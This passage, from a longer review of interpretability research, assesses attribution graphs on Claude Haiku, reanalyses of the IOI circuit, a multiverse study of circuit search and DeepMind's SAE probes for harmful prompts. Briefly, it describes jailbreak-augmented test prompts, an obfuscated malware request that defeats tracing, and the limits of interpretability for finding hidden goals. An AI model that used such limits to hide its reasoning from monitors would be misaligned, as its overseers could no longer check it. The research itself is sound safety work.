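They keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This removes roughly 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. They chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. On another acronym prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55.

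People then label each feature by hand, mostly from texts that activate it, and merge features that play similar parts into "supernodes". For example, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts become one supernode, because all that matters here is that the word begins with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They didn't measure whether the groupings were coherent. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts.

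Feature labels can also be wrong. For two-digit addition, the team could check a feature against all 10,000 possible additions. They found that a feature they had labeled as marking any sum ending in 5 was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't check a feature against every possible input in ordinary language.

Lindsey and colleagues treat the finished diagram as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the real model. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the diagram shows one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, which makes the test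 more convincing.

But the tests are lenient in other respects. The researchers usually try the intervention at several layers and report the layer with the largest effect. They often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal value to change the output. Some predicted effects are also guaranteed, because the intervention adds the same vectors that defined the edge.

Some tests fail despite this leniency. When studying why Haiku declines questions about unknown people, Lindsey and colleagues found features for unfamiliar names that appeared to promote refusal. Activating these features on a question about Michael Jordan didn't make the model refuse. They took this result, and their need for strong interventions elsewhere, as signs that they had found only part of the mechanism.

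### The estimate of a quarter

Near the start of their paper, Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs provide "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. They call the published examples success cases and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is therefore the share of prompts on which the team learned something, which is a weaker standard than explaining the answer. It isn't comparable to Udell's two matches out of five, because he judged only the last feature in each graph.

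They don't say how many prompts they tried, how they chose them, or what made an insight satisfying. Ameisen and colleagues do list some of the prompts they wrote while developing the method, such as `7 14 21 28 35` and `The opposite of "hot" is "`, and they scored their graphs on 260 snippets of ordinary text, but the estimate isn't tied to either set. Short prompts that exercise one simple ability should be easier to trace than ordinary text, but a team interested in planning or hidden goals will also have tried unusually hard cases. It's unclear whether the choice of prompts raised or lowered the estimate.

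The two papers describe the types of failure and illustrate some with worked examples and interactive graphs. They don't report how many prompts failed for each reason, so readers can't tell which limitation accounts for most of the other three quarters of prompts.

One case study shows how hard such a count would be. Before Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words can activate, such as "rabbit" and "habit" to rhyme with "grab it". The researchers found these planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or Haiku may not have planned. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they used their method to search a model for dangerous reasoning and found none, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

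The estimate also depends on the team's own judgement of what it learned. Lindsey and colleagues think the graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they call this answer subjective and note that they didn't preregister hypotheses or run a blinded comparison.

### Unexplained attention

The most damaging gap is that the graphs show what information an attention head moved from one token to another but not why the head attended to that token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and its graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one. The graph omits the interesting step, in which a head finds the word that followed "Aunt" before. Researchers had already explained this mechanism, called induction, in much smaller models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be seen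 as a regression here.

The method fails in the same way on multiple-choice questions. When asked when World War II ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945, and the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the prompt. The graph doesn't show why Haiku chose B over the other letters, a step that Lieberum and colleagues could only partly explain in Chinchilla.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offered a repair. They wrote that the missing information had made the original graphs useless for many prompts. Before the final scaling, a head's attention score is a product of the vectors at the two positions:

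$$s = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Here $x_q$ is the vector for the attending token, $x_k$ is the vector for a token it might attend to, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. If each vector is a sum of feature activations $a_i$ times directions $v_i$, plus a bias and an error, the score splits into terms for pairs of features, $a_i a_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j$. The researchers rank the pairs by size to see which features led the head to attend to a token.

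On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-and-uncle signal at "Sally" made Haiku predict generic aunt names instead. On the World War II question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the answer. The method doesn't automatically explain why a head didn't attend to other tokens, which can matter because tokens compete for its attention.

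To make this work, the team had to give up cross-layer transcoders for these graphs. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they needed features at every layer to break the routes into single steps. They tried adding attention features to the transcoder graphs, and also replacing the attention layers with transcoder-like components, but in both cases errors accumulated until error nodes dominated. They settled on SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer, which is closer to what Udell had used. The drawback is that influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied.

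Kamath and colleagues present several successes but no new estimate of how often the method works. Even on the World War II question, they couldn't trace how Haiku computed the "correct answer" feature, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

### Dark matter and other gaps

Ameisen and colleagues call the computation their features miss "dark matter". On Haiku, the largest transcoder left a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%, compared with about 12% on the research model. In one example, a user asks for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and Haiku refuses. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This is a problem for using the method to study attacks, since attackers often write strange prompts.

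By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, but a model may answer a question because something suppressed its tendency to decline. Lindsey and colleagues found such a mechanism by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but they had to guess what to compare, which the method is otherwise meant to avoid.

Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for one feature active on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders produced narrower features. A researcher who wants to show that one mechanism operates on many prompts must first decide which of these narrow features belong together.

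Finally, the transcoder may reproduce an MLP's output by a different route from the model's own. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the corrected replacement and the real model and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In a more favourable test on 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. The edges therefore give a fair indication of which features matter, but long chains of edges are less reliable.

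### Greater-than with the new tools

The greater-than task suited Goodfire's replication on GPT-2 small because its circuit was already known and depends heavily on MLPs. Goodfire trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features and built a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then measured how strongly each influential feature promoted every possible end year as the start year varied.

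Several features correctly promoted larger numbers. But the feature with the most influence on the prediction "18" promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Other features responded only to a narrow range of start years, one to those between 06 and 14 and another only to 11. One of the more influential features, ranked 14th of 137, did the opposite of the task and promoted small numbers after small start years. Hanna's team had found neurons that promoted different end years depending on the start year, as a comparison requires.

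The replication also found a feature that Hanna and colleagues had not reported. It promotes even end years after odd start years, and in ordinary text it activates just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general signal for opposites.

Goodfire considers the replication a success because the transcoder found relevant features without the laborious experiments that Hanna and colleagues had designed for the task. That is a fair judgment of the features, but the published ones were hand-picked, and Goodfire describes no interventions to check whether GPT-2 uses them. A reader who saw these features without the earlier circuit might conclude that GPT-2 uses a collection of special cases.

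The difference may come from how Goodfire searched. It chose features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues had combined many. Goodfire suggests that averaging over prompts might remove the distractors. It also measured each feature in isolation, with a technique designed for ordinary transformers. For several features, the role implied by this measurement differed from the one implied by the texts that activated the feature most strongly, and Goodfire couldn't explain the mismatch.

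Replications like this need a trained transcoder, and training one can take a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, would take about 210 hours on a single high-end H100 chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9B version about 3,800 hours. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, with graphs that anyone can explore on the website Neuronpedia. The library takes a model with ready-made transcoders, computes the graph for a prompt, and lets users change features and watch the output. Outsiders can therefore choose their own prompts and count the failures, which would give a success rate over a known number of prompts.

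### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs directly on the research model, with 10 million features each. They give these values for example graphs:

| Measure | Prompt | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length from input to output | Capital-city analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
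| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. Cross-layer transcoders make it much easier to trace a path all the way back to the input, which Udell found difficult, but on this prompt they explain only slightly more of what enters each node. Across the researchers' wider sample, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graphs more than any other change they made.

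Shorter paths can also reduce accuracy. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph leaves out this exchange, so it is wrong if the real model works that way. When the researchers perturbed the replacement models and compared them with the real model, the two designs were about equally faithful in direction. Per-layer transcoders were closer in size one layer later, though their errors then grew slightly faster. Larger cross-layer transcoders also seemed slightly less faithful, so adding features may not solve the problem.

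Cross-layer transcoders therefore fix some of the problems in Udell's project. They remove repeated features and the breaks in a chain that occur when one layer's dictionary lacks a feature. They don't address attention, and Kamath and colleagues went back to one dictionary per layer when they did address it.

The graphs also don't solve the problem that Google DeepMind's team could not solve, which is how a model turns a name into facts about the person. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues' graph of the research model shows one path from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from the name to basketball. Suppressing either group of features strongly affected the answer. But for the lookup itself, they merged a layer-1 feature for "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and some that respond to unrelated things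 into a single box. One of these responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. The diagram shows where the lookup happens but not how it works, much as Nanda's team had recommended treating it.

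## Reanalyses of the best-known language model circuit

When Udell gave up on SAE circuits, he said they had failed to meet the standard set by an older explanation, the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Other teams have since tested that circuit in new ways and rerun the search for it under different settings. Parts of the original account have held up, but the claim to have found *the* circuit for the task looks much weaker than it did in 2022.

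### The circuit and the test it failed

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They describe a three-step procedure: find all the names so far, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. They found 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that carry this out. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first one and signal the repetition. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two more groups detect the repetition by another route, one makes the right answer less likely, and one takes over the copying if the name movers are disabled.

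Wang and colleagues measured how much higher the model scored "Mary" than "John" in its raw outputs, a gap that averaged 3.56. When they replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average, 87% of the gap remained. They left the MLPs alone, although GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. They also used their explanation to predict that, if the model works by spotting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

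The backup heads turned up by accident. When the team disabled all the name movers, the score fell only 5%, because other heads took over. This made them doubt that faithfulness was enough, so they devised a harder test called completeness. It involves removing the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, then comparing the scores $F$ of what remains:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

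If the circuit includes everything the model uses, this difference should be small whichever heads are removed. It was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. The team then added heads to $K$ one at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and found sets for which it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the team usually couldn't say what the heads in a set had in common.

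Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the answer. Its score differed from the model's by 0.10, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but it failed even the milder completeness tests. A researcher who ranked the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have picked the worse account. They said in their introduction that the full circuit failed the hardest tests, so the later reanalyses extended a known problem.

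### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

Two years later, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into statistical tests. They applied the tests to the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, to two Tracr models whose circuits they knew in advance, and to two circuits in much smaller transformers. One of these last two circuits continues repeated sequences (induction), and the other predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

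The first of three strict tests, equivalence, checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. The circuit fails if it outscores the full model clearly more or less often than half the time, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points either way. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the score of what remains is still statistically related to the full model's score. If the circuit accounts for all of the model's performance, the two scores should be unrelated.

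A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary edges. To estimate how much removing an unnecessary edge changes the score, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one edge of that path, and recorded the change, repeating this 10,000 times for IOI and greater-than. They counted an edge of the original circuit as unnecessary if they could show that removing it did not change the score unusually much compared with these random changes.

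| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Tracr results show that a correct circuit can pass all three tests. But the equivalence test is oddly harsh, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass. Wang's team had already reported that the IOI circuit falls 13% short of the model on average, so its failure on this test adds little.

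The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues removed edges from the published circuits, starting with the least important. They could drop about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The IOI circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' own minimality test, since every head made a difference of at least 1% of the score in some comparison. The results don't conflict, because Wang and colleagues tested heads while Shi and colleagues tested the edges between them, and a head can matter even if some of its edges don't.

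The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is a weak test, because a random circuit missing a tenth of the edges will nearly always lack something the task needs, but it rules out the possibility that the published circuits were arbitrary. When Shi and colleagues patched in activations from a different prompt, corrupting only the IOI circuit did more damage than corrupting the whole model. The effect vanished when they set activations to zero instead. They concluded that the damage done by removing a circuit isn't enough on its own to establish the circuit's quality.

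Passing the strict tests is also weaker evidence than it seems. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real one.

Makou and colleagues cite two other reanalyses that changed the prompts. A 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. A 2026 study by Franco and colleagues found that different sentence templates led to different families of IOI circuits. The same name mover head could carry different signals in different templates while keeping its general role. This suggests that the roles Wang's team assigned to the heads may hold across more templates than the exact connections between them.

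### Fifteen thousand versions of one analysis

All these tests started from the published circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a preprint dated 12 August, instead reran the search for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under thousands of different settings. This is a multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible version of an analysis and reporting the full spread of results. The method comes from psychology, where researchers had shown that undisclosed choices let an analyst present almost anything as statistically significant.

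Mahale's motive was legal. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation that covers the system's "general logic". Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and tools would file the same documentation if they based it on a circuit.

The study varied seven choices and took every option from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
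| Objective the search uses to score edges | 7 |
| How to ablate an edge | 7 |
| Which corrupted prompts to patch from | 4 |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so they count once each. The other five are each combined with all four kinds of corrupted prompt, for a total of 22 combinations. Multiplying by the objectives, wordings and seeds gives 1,540 searches. Applying four metrics and three thresholds to each search gives 18,480 versions of the analysis, which Mahale calls specifications.

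A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file. At the main level of detail, the statement records whether the circuit lies mostly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible statements. Mahale didn't use a language model for this step because variation in its output would have been mixed with variation between the circuits.

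Mahale preregistered the study by committing the analysis plan to the project's public code repository, with a tag and timestamp, before the main run. The decision thresholds date from 6 August. Under one of them, the statements would count as unstable if two specifications disagreed more than 20% of the time. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, so that the paper could not present either outcome as a surprise, and logged the date of every later deviation and whether the affected result was already known. A commit in the project's own repository is weaker proof of timing than an outside registry's record, but it lets readers compare the plan with the paper.

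More than half of the planned analyses produced no statement. All 220 searches using one of the seven objectives crashed because of an error in the software library. Mahale reported the exclusion but did not fix the error, because the library was part of what the study was testing. Excluding that objective left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them (52.3%), and the other 7,561 each produced a statement.

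The share of specifications discarded for failing to produce a circuit varied widely by metric. It was only 0.3% for comprehensiveness (how much the model loses without the circuit), but 63.0% for KL divergence (the distance between the circuit's and the model's output probabilities), 67.9% for logit difference (the measure Wang's team had used), and 77.9% for sufficiency (how well the circuit does alone). As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned quarter. Mahale had seen this imbalance in a small trial and disclosed it before locking the plan.

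### Measuring how often the answer changes

The main result is the flip rate, the chance that two specifications picked at random disagree about what to file:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that yield statement $c$, so each term in the sum is the chance that both picks yield statement $c$. Suppose five analysts study the same model, and three conclude that the circuit is in the early layers while two conclude that it is in the late layers. Then

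$$F = 1 - \left(\frac{3}{5} \times \frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{5} \times \frac{1}{4}\right) = 1 - 0.4 = 0.6$$

Counting by hand gives the same answer. Of the ten pairs of analysts, three agree on "early" and one agrees on "late", so the other six disagree.

The flip rate across the 7,561 specifications was 73.2%, where the maximum with nine possible statements is about 89%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of specifications. The next, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale had decided in advance that a statement would be fit to file only if at least 80% of specifications agreed on it, which was the loosest of three standards.

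Standardising one choice doesn't solve the problem. Even if all analysts used the same metric, the choice that mattered most, the flip rate would still be 59.4%. The random seed hardly mattered. Mahale also found that the choices that most affected circuit size differed from those that most affected the statement. Most of the variation in size came from the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts, so a regulator who standardised the ablation method to make circuits look alike would barely improve the agreement between filings.

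### How much of this is circuit size

The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, with a third at the minimum and more than a quarter at the maximum. Since the statement mentions size, circuits this different will often yield different statements regardless of what they show about the mechanism. The two most common statements may also conflict less than Mahale suggests, because a small circuit in the late layers can be part of a large one that lies mostly in the early layers.

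Mahale checked this by comparing only circuits with the same number of edges, and the flip rate fell to 27.5%. When the statement also left out the size and recorded only the layers, the rate was 27.1%. Both figures are above the preregistered limit of 20%, and both average over very different cases. Circuits of the same size always yielded the same statement at 5,000 or 10,000 edges, but at smaller sizes, which a person might hope to explain, between 34% and 58% of pairs gave different statements.

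The overlap figure needs more caution. Mahale compared every pair of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number in at least one of them, and the median was 4%. But a circuit of 10 edges can't overlap by more than 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. By Mahale's counts of circuits at each size, about 47% of pairs include one circuit at least 25 times as large as the other, and none of those pairs can overlap by more than 4%. The median therefore reflects how widely the settings varied circuit size more than whether circuits of similar size use the same edges. Mahale lists three pooled results that circuit size distorted, but doesn't include the overlap among them.

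Mahale also drew random sets of edges to match the sizes of the real circuits and ran them through the same program. At a fixed size, the real circuits were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3% for the random ones. Across all sizes, the random circuits were more stable, at 67.7% compared with 73.2%, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 attention heads and MLPs and so always yields the same statement. The search does find something about the model, though not enough for two analysts to agree reliably.

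Preregistration did not prevent these misleading pooled figures, but it obliged Mahale to report them, and the breakdown by size appears beside them.

The study is a single-author preprint covering one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared. The study also tested only settings that one software library offers, and Mahale argues that the true flip rate across the field's methods must therefore be at least as high. That doesn't follow, because the flip rate is an average over pairs, and adding methods that agreed with the most common statement would lower it. Real analysts also wouldn't choose evenly among the 7,561 specifications. If most of them followed the same few published recipes, they would disagree less than 73% of the time, though their agreement would come from habit.

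### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuit research can be defended even if all of Mahale's figures are correct. If many different subgraphs carry out the same computation, two analysts who report different edges may both be right about how the model works. Makou and colleagues had argued this in June 2026 using a copying task in Pythia models, where circuits found on rarer words also worked on prompts with more common words, and vice versa.

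They also repeated each search three times on prompts with words from the same frequency range. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits, compared with 68–73% in the smallest. Yet a circuit from one search was almost exactly as accurate on another search's prompts as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. They got similar results on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. They concluded that a search finds one of many equivalent circuits, and recommended running it several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

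Mahale responded by testing whether the circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts, as interchangeable circuits should. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.015. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale took this to show that the circuits do not carry out one mechanism in different forms.

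This reply is weaker than it looks because many of the circuits barely worked. The smallest were right on about 51% of prompts, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. Two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero, which is not evidence about whether two working circuits are equivalent. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so for them kappa measures only whether they make the same few mistakes. Kappa was below 0.05 at every size, so they generally make different ones. This difference between the circuits is real, but it could come from noise in a shared computation.

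The same correction also weakens one of Makou and colleagues' arguments. They report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models were either both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. Those circuits' average accuracies were between 88% and 96%. Two circuits this accurate would agree on about 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated.

Their better evidence comes from interventions in the four larger models. They took the internal state at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another prompt whose words had a different frequency. The output followed the inserted state in at least 94% of cases, about as often as when both prompts used words of similar frequency. Mahale ran no test of this kind and didn't report how well circuits found under one setting worked on prompts from another.

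The two studies also used different search methods. Makou's team ran ACDC with fixed settings and changed only the words, while Mahale varied the settings and used faster, gradient-based methods. When Makou and colleagues tried one of these gradient methods at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, it recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. Some of Mahale's variation may therefore come from settings that return bad circuits, and some from settings that return different good ones. Comparing only circuits above a fixed accuracy could separate these two causes. The distinction matters less for a company filing a report, which would have to justify its choice of settings either way.

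Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits are a clearer example of non-uniqueness. They shared almost no edges, yet each did the task perfectly on its own, so neither bad settings nor a large difference in size can explain how much they differed.

### Scores that change from prompt to prompt

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked for the source of the instability in the measurements. A circuit search scores each edge on each prompt, averages the scores over a dataset, and keeps the edges with high averages. They treated the result as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll, and measured how much it would vary from one sample to another.

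They first computed the scores exactly in GPT-2 small by patching every edge on every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its average, so an edge doesn't have one fixed importance for a task even when its scores are exact. Edge attribution patching, the common gradient-based approximation, increased the variation, and the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

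To see how this affected whole circuits, they created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and ran the circuit search again on each one. Across three models and three tasks, including IOI, pairs of circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts. Rewording the prompts gave an overlap of 80%, so the searches were more sensitive to which prompts were sampled than to their wording. Circuits from Llama models with about a billion parameters were less stable than those from GPT-2 small. The team tentatively suggested calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap under this kind of resampling is above 80%.

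Changing the search method had larger effects, though some of the most striking numbers come from tiny circuits. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of the method found IOI circuits of six and nine edges with an overlap of 7%, which is one shared edge. Both circuits gave a different answer from the model on 69% of prompts, so neither explained the behaviour, and we can learn little from their disagreement. The greater-than task is a better example because the two versions' circuits each matched the model's answer on about 80% of prompts. Those circuits had 10 and 28 edges and must have shared three.

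Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-uniqueness, in which several circuits fit and even unlimited data would not single one out. Instability can result from too few prompts or a crude approximation, so better methods could reduce it. Makou and colleagues describe earlier work in which Méloux's group demonstrated non-uniqueness in tiny networks trained on logical functions. Méloux's group listed every candidate explanation and found many circuits with no errors. The team acknowledges that its 2026 results are consistent with the same problem in language models but don't prove it. The team also tested only the gradient family of search methods, and could compute exact scores only for GPT-2 small, on two tasks.

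### Twenty tries at a clean result

All this variation gives a researcher many chances to find a tidy circuit. Suppose that there is no simple circuit for some behaviour, but that any one setting has a 10% chance of returning a neat-looking one by luck. The chance that 20 independent tries all fail is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

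Five independent tries give a 41% chance, and ten give 65%. Real tries share a model and often the same prompts, so they aren't independent, which usually lowers the chance. But few searches stop at one setting, and Mahale's grid had thousands, all built from published options.

A researcher can adjust settings until a graph looks clean without being dishonest. Someone who gets a messy graph will reasonably suspect the settings, change the threshold or the ablation method, and stop once the graph is clean, because the problem seems to have gone away. Wang's team used averages to ablate heads partly because zeros gave noisy results, and said so in the paper. Drori used zeros because they gave smaller circuits, and later regretted it. Either choice is defensible. But if a paper reports only the final setting, readers can't distinguish a result that appeared at once from one that took 20 attempts.

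Testing the final circuit on new prompts would catch some lucky results, but not all the effects of choosing among settings. A circuit found with the twentieth setting tried may be perfectly faithful on new prompts, and the researcher can fairly claim that it does the task. But the other 19 attempts count against the stronger claim that this circuit is how the model does the task.

Mahale's figures show how easily a researcher could confirm an expectation this way. A researcher who expects a small circuit in the late layers, and tries specifications at random from the 7,561 that yielded a statement, would have an 81% chance of finding support within five tries, since 28.5% of those specifications support that conclusion. A researcher who expects a large circuit in the early layers would have a 93% chance within five tries. Both could report their preferred answer about the same model and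 task, and cite a published method for every choice they made.

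## Google DeepMind's retreat from full reverse-engineering

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and in December it gave up the wider goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Neel Nanda had already credited the abandoned factual recall project with turning him away from such ambitions.

### Testing SAE features on harmful prompts

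The team had put a lot of effort into SAEs without knowing how well they worked. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so nobody can check an SAE's features against one. In a forum post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that they had therefore looked for a practical task on which SAEs could compete with ordinary tools. They reasoned that if SAEs would matter later, they should already make something new possible.

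The DeepMind team chose to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into complying) to some harmful prompts and turned some into innocent requests, for example by asking how many words the harmful text contained. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that had not appeared in training.

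One classifier was a linear probe on the model's whole activation, and the other was a sparse probe that could use only 1 to 50 SAE features. The team expected the sparse probe to do better on the unfamiliar prompts because, if a few features stood for concepts such as danger or violence, a classifier limited to them would have less room to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe performed best, with a ROC AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training prompts. A sparse probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap.

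The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. It scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations on new prompts of the familiar kind, and 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar ones. The SAE had therefore discarded some information that helped detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in an early version of the task. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, which the team noticed when a feature for question marks separated the two datasets well. The team removed such cues before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the cues, so the comparison slightly favoured the probe.

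The experiment tested the SAE features that researchers use as parts of circuits, but it did not test any circuit. The result gives some reason to distrust graphs built from these features, though features that classify prompts poorly could still help explain how a model completes a sentence.

Smith and colleagues also couldn't tell why the sparse probes had failed. The SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. Sam Marks, who had worked on sparse feature circuits, emphasized the second possibility in the comments. He argued that the test showed a limit of interpretability in general, and that he had seen little reason to expect interpretability to help in this setting.

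Marks thought SAE features were more promising when nobody has data that isolates an unwanted concept. His team had used them to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled for gender. He conceded that deleting gendered words had since proved effective too, so the task was easier than he had thought.

Another commenter pointed out that the labels reflected a human idea of harm, while an SAE is supposed to find the model's own concepts. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse. That would be a fairer test for circuit research, which tries to explain what a model does.

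The team called its probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It also cited other groups' failures to steer models or remove knowledge from them with SAEs, and the scarcity of clear successes. It did not abandon SAEs, which it still considered useful for exploring data and unexpected behaviour, but it guessed that the field had invested too much in them.

### Two further checks on SAEs

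Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported one of the parallel results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They tested SAE probes under four difficult conditions: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better than ordinary probes on some datasets, but the team couldn't design a combination of the two that consistently beat ordinary probes alone. Simple methods also did about as well as SAEs at finding accidental cues and poor-quality data. Nanda and Rajamanoharan contributed to both this paper and the DeepMind post, so the two results aren't fully independent, but the paper covers a much wider range of conditions.

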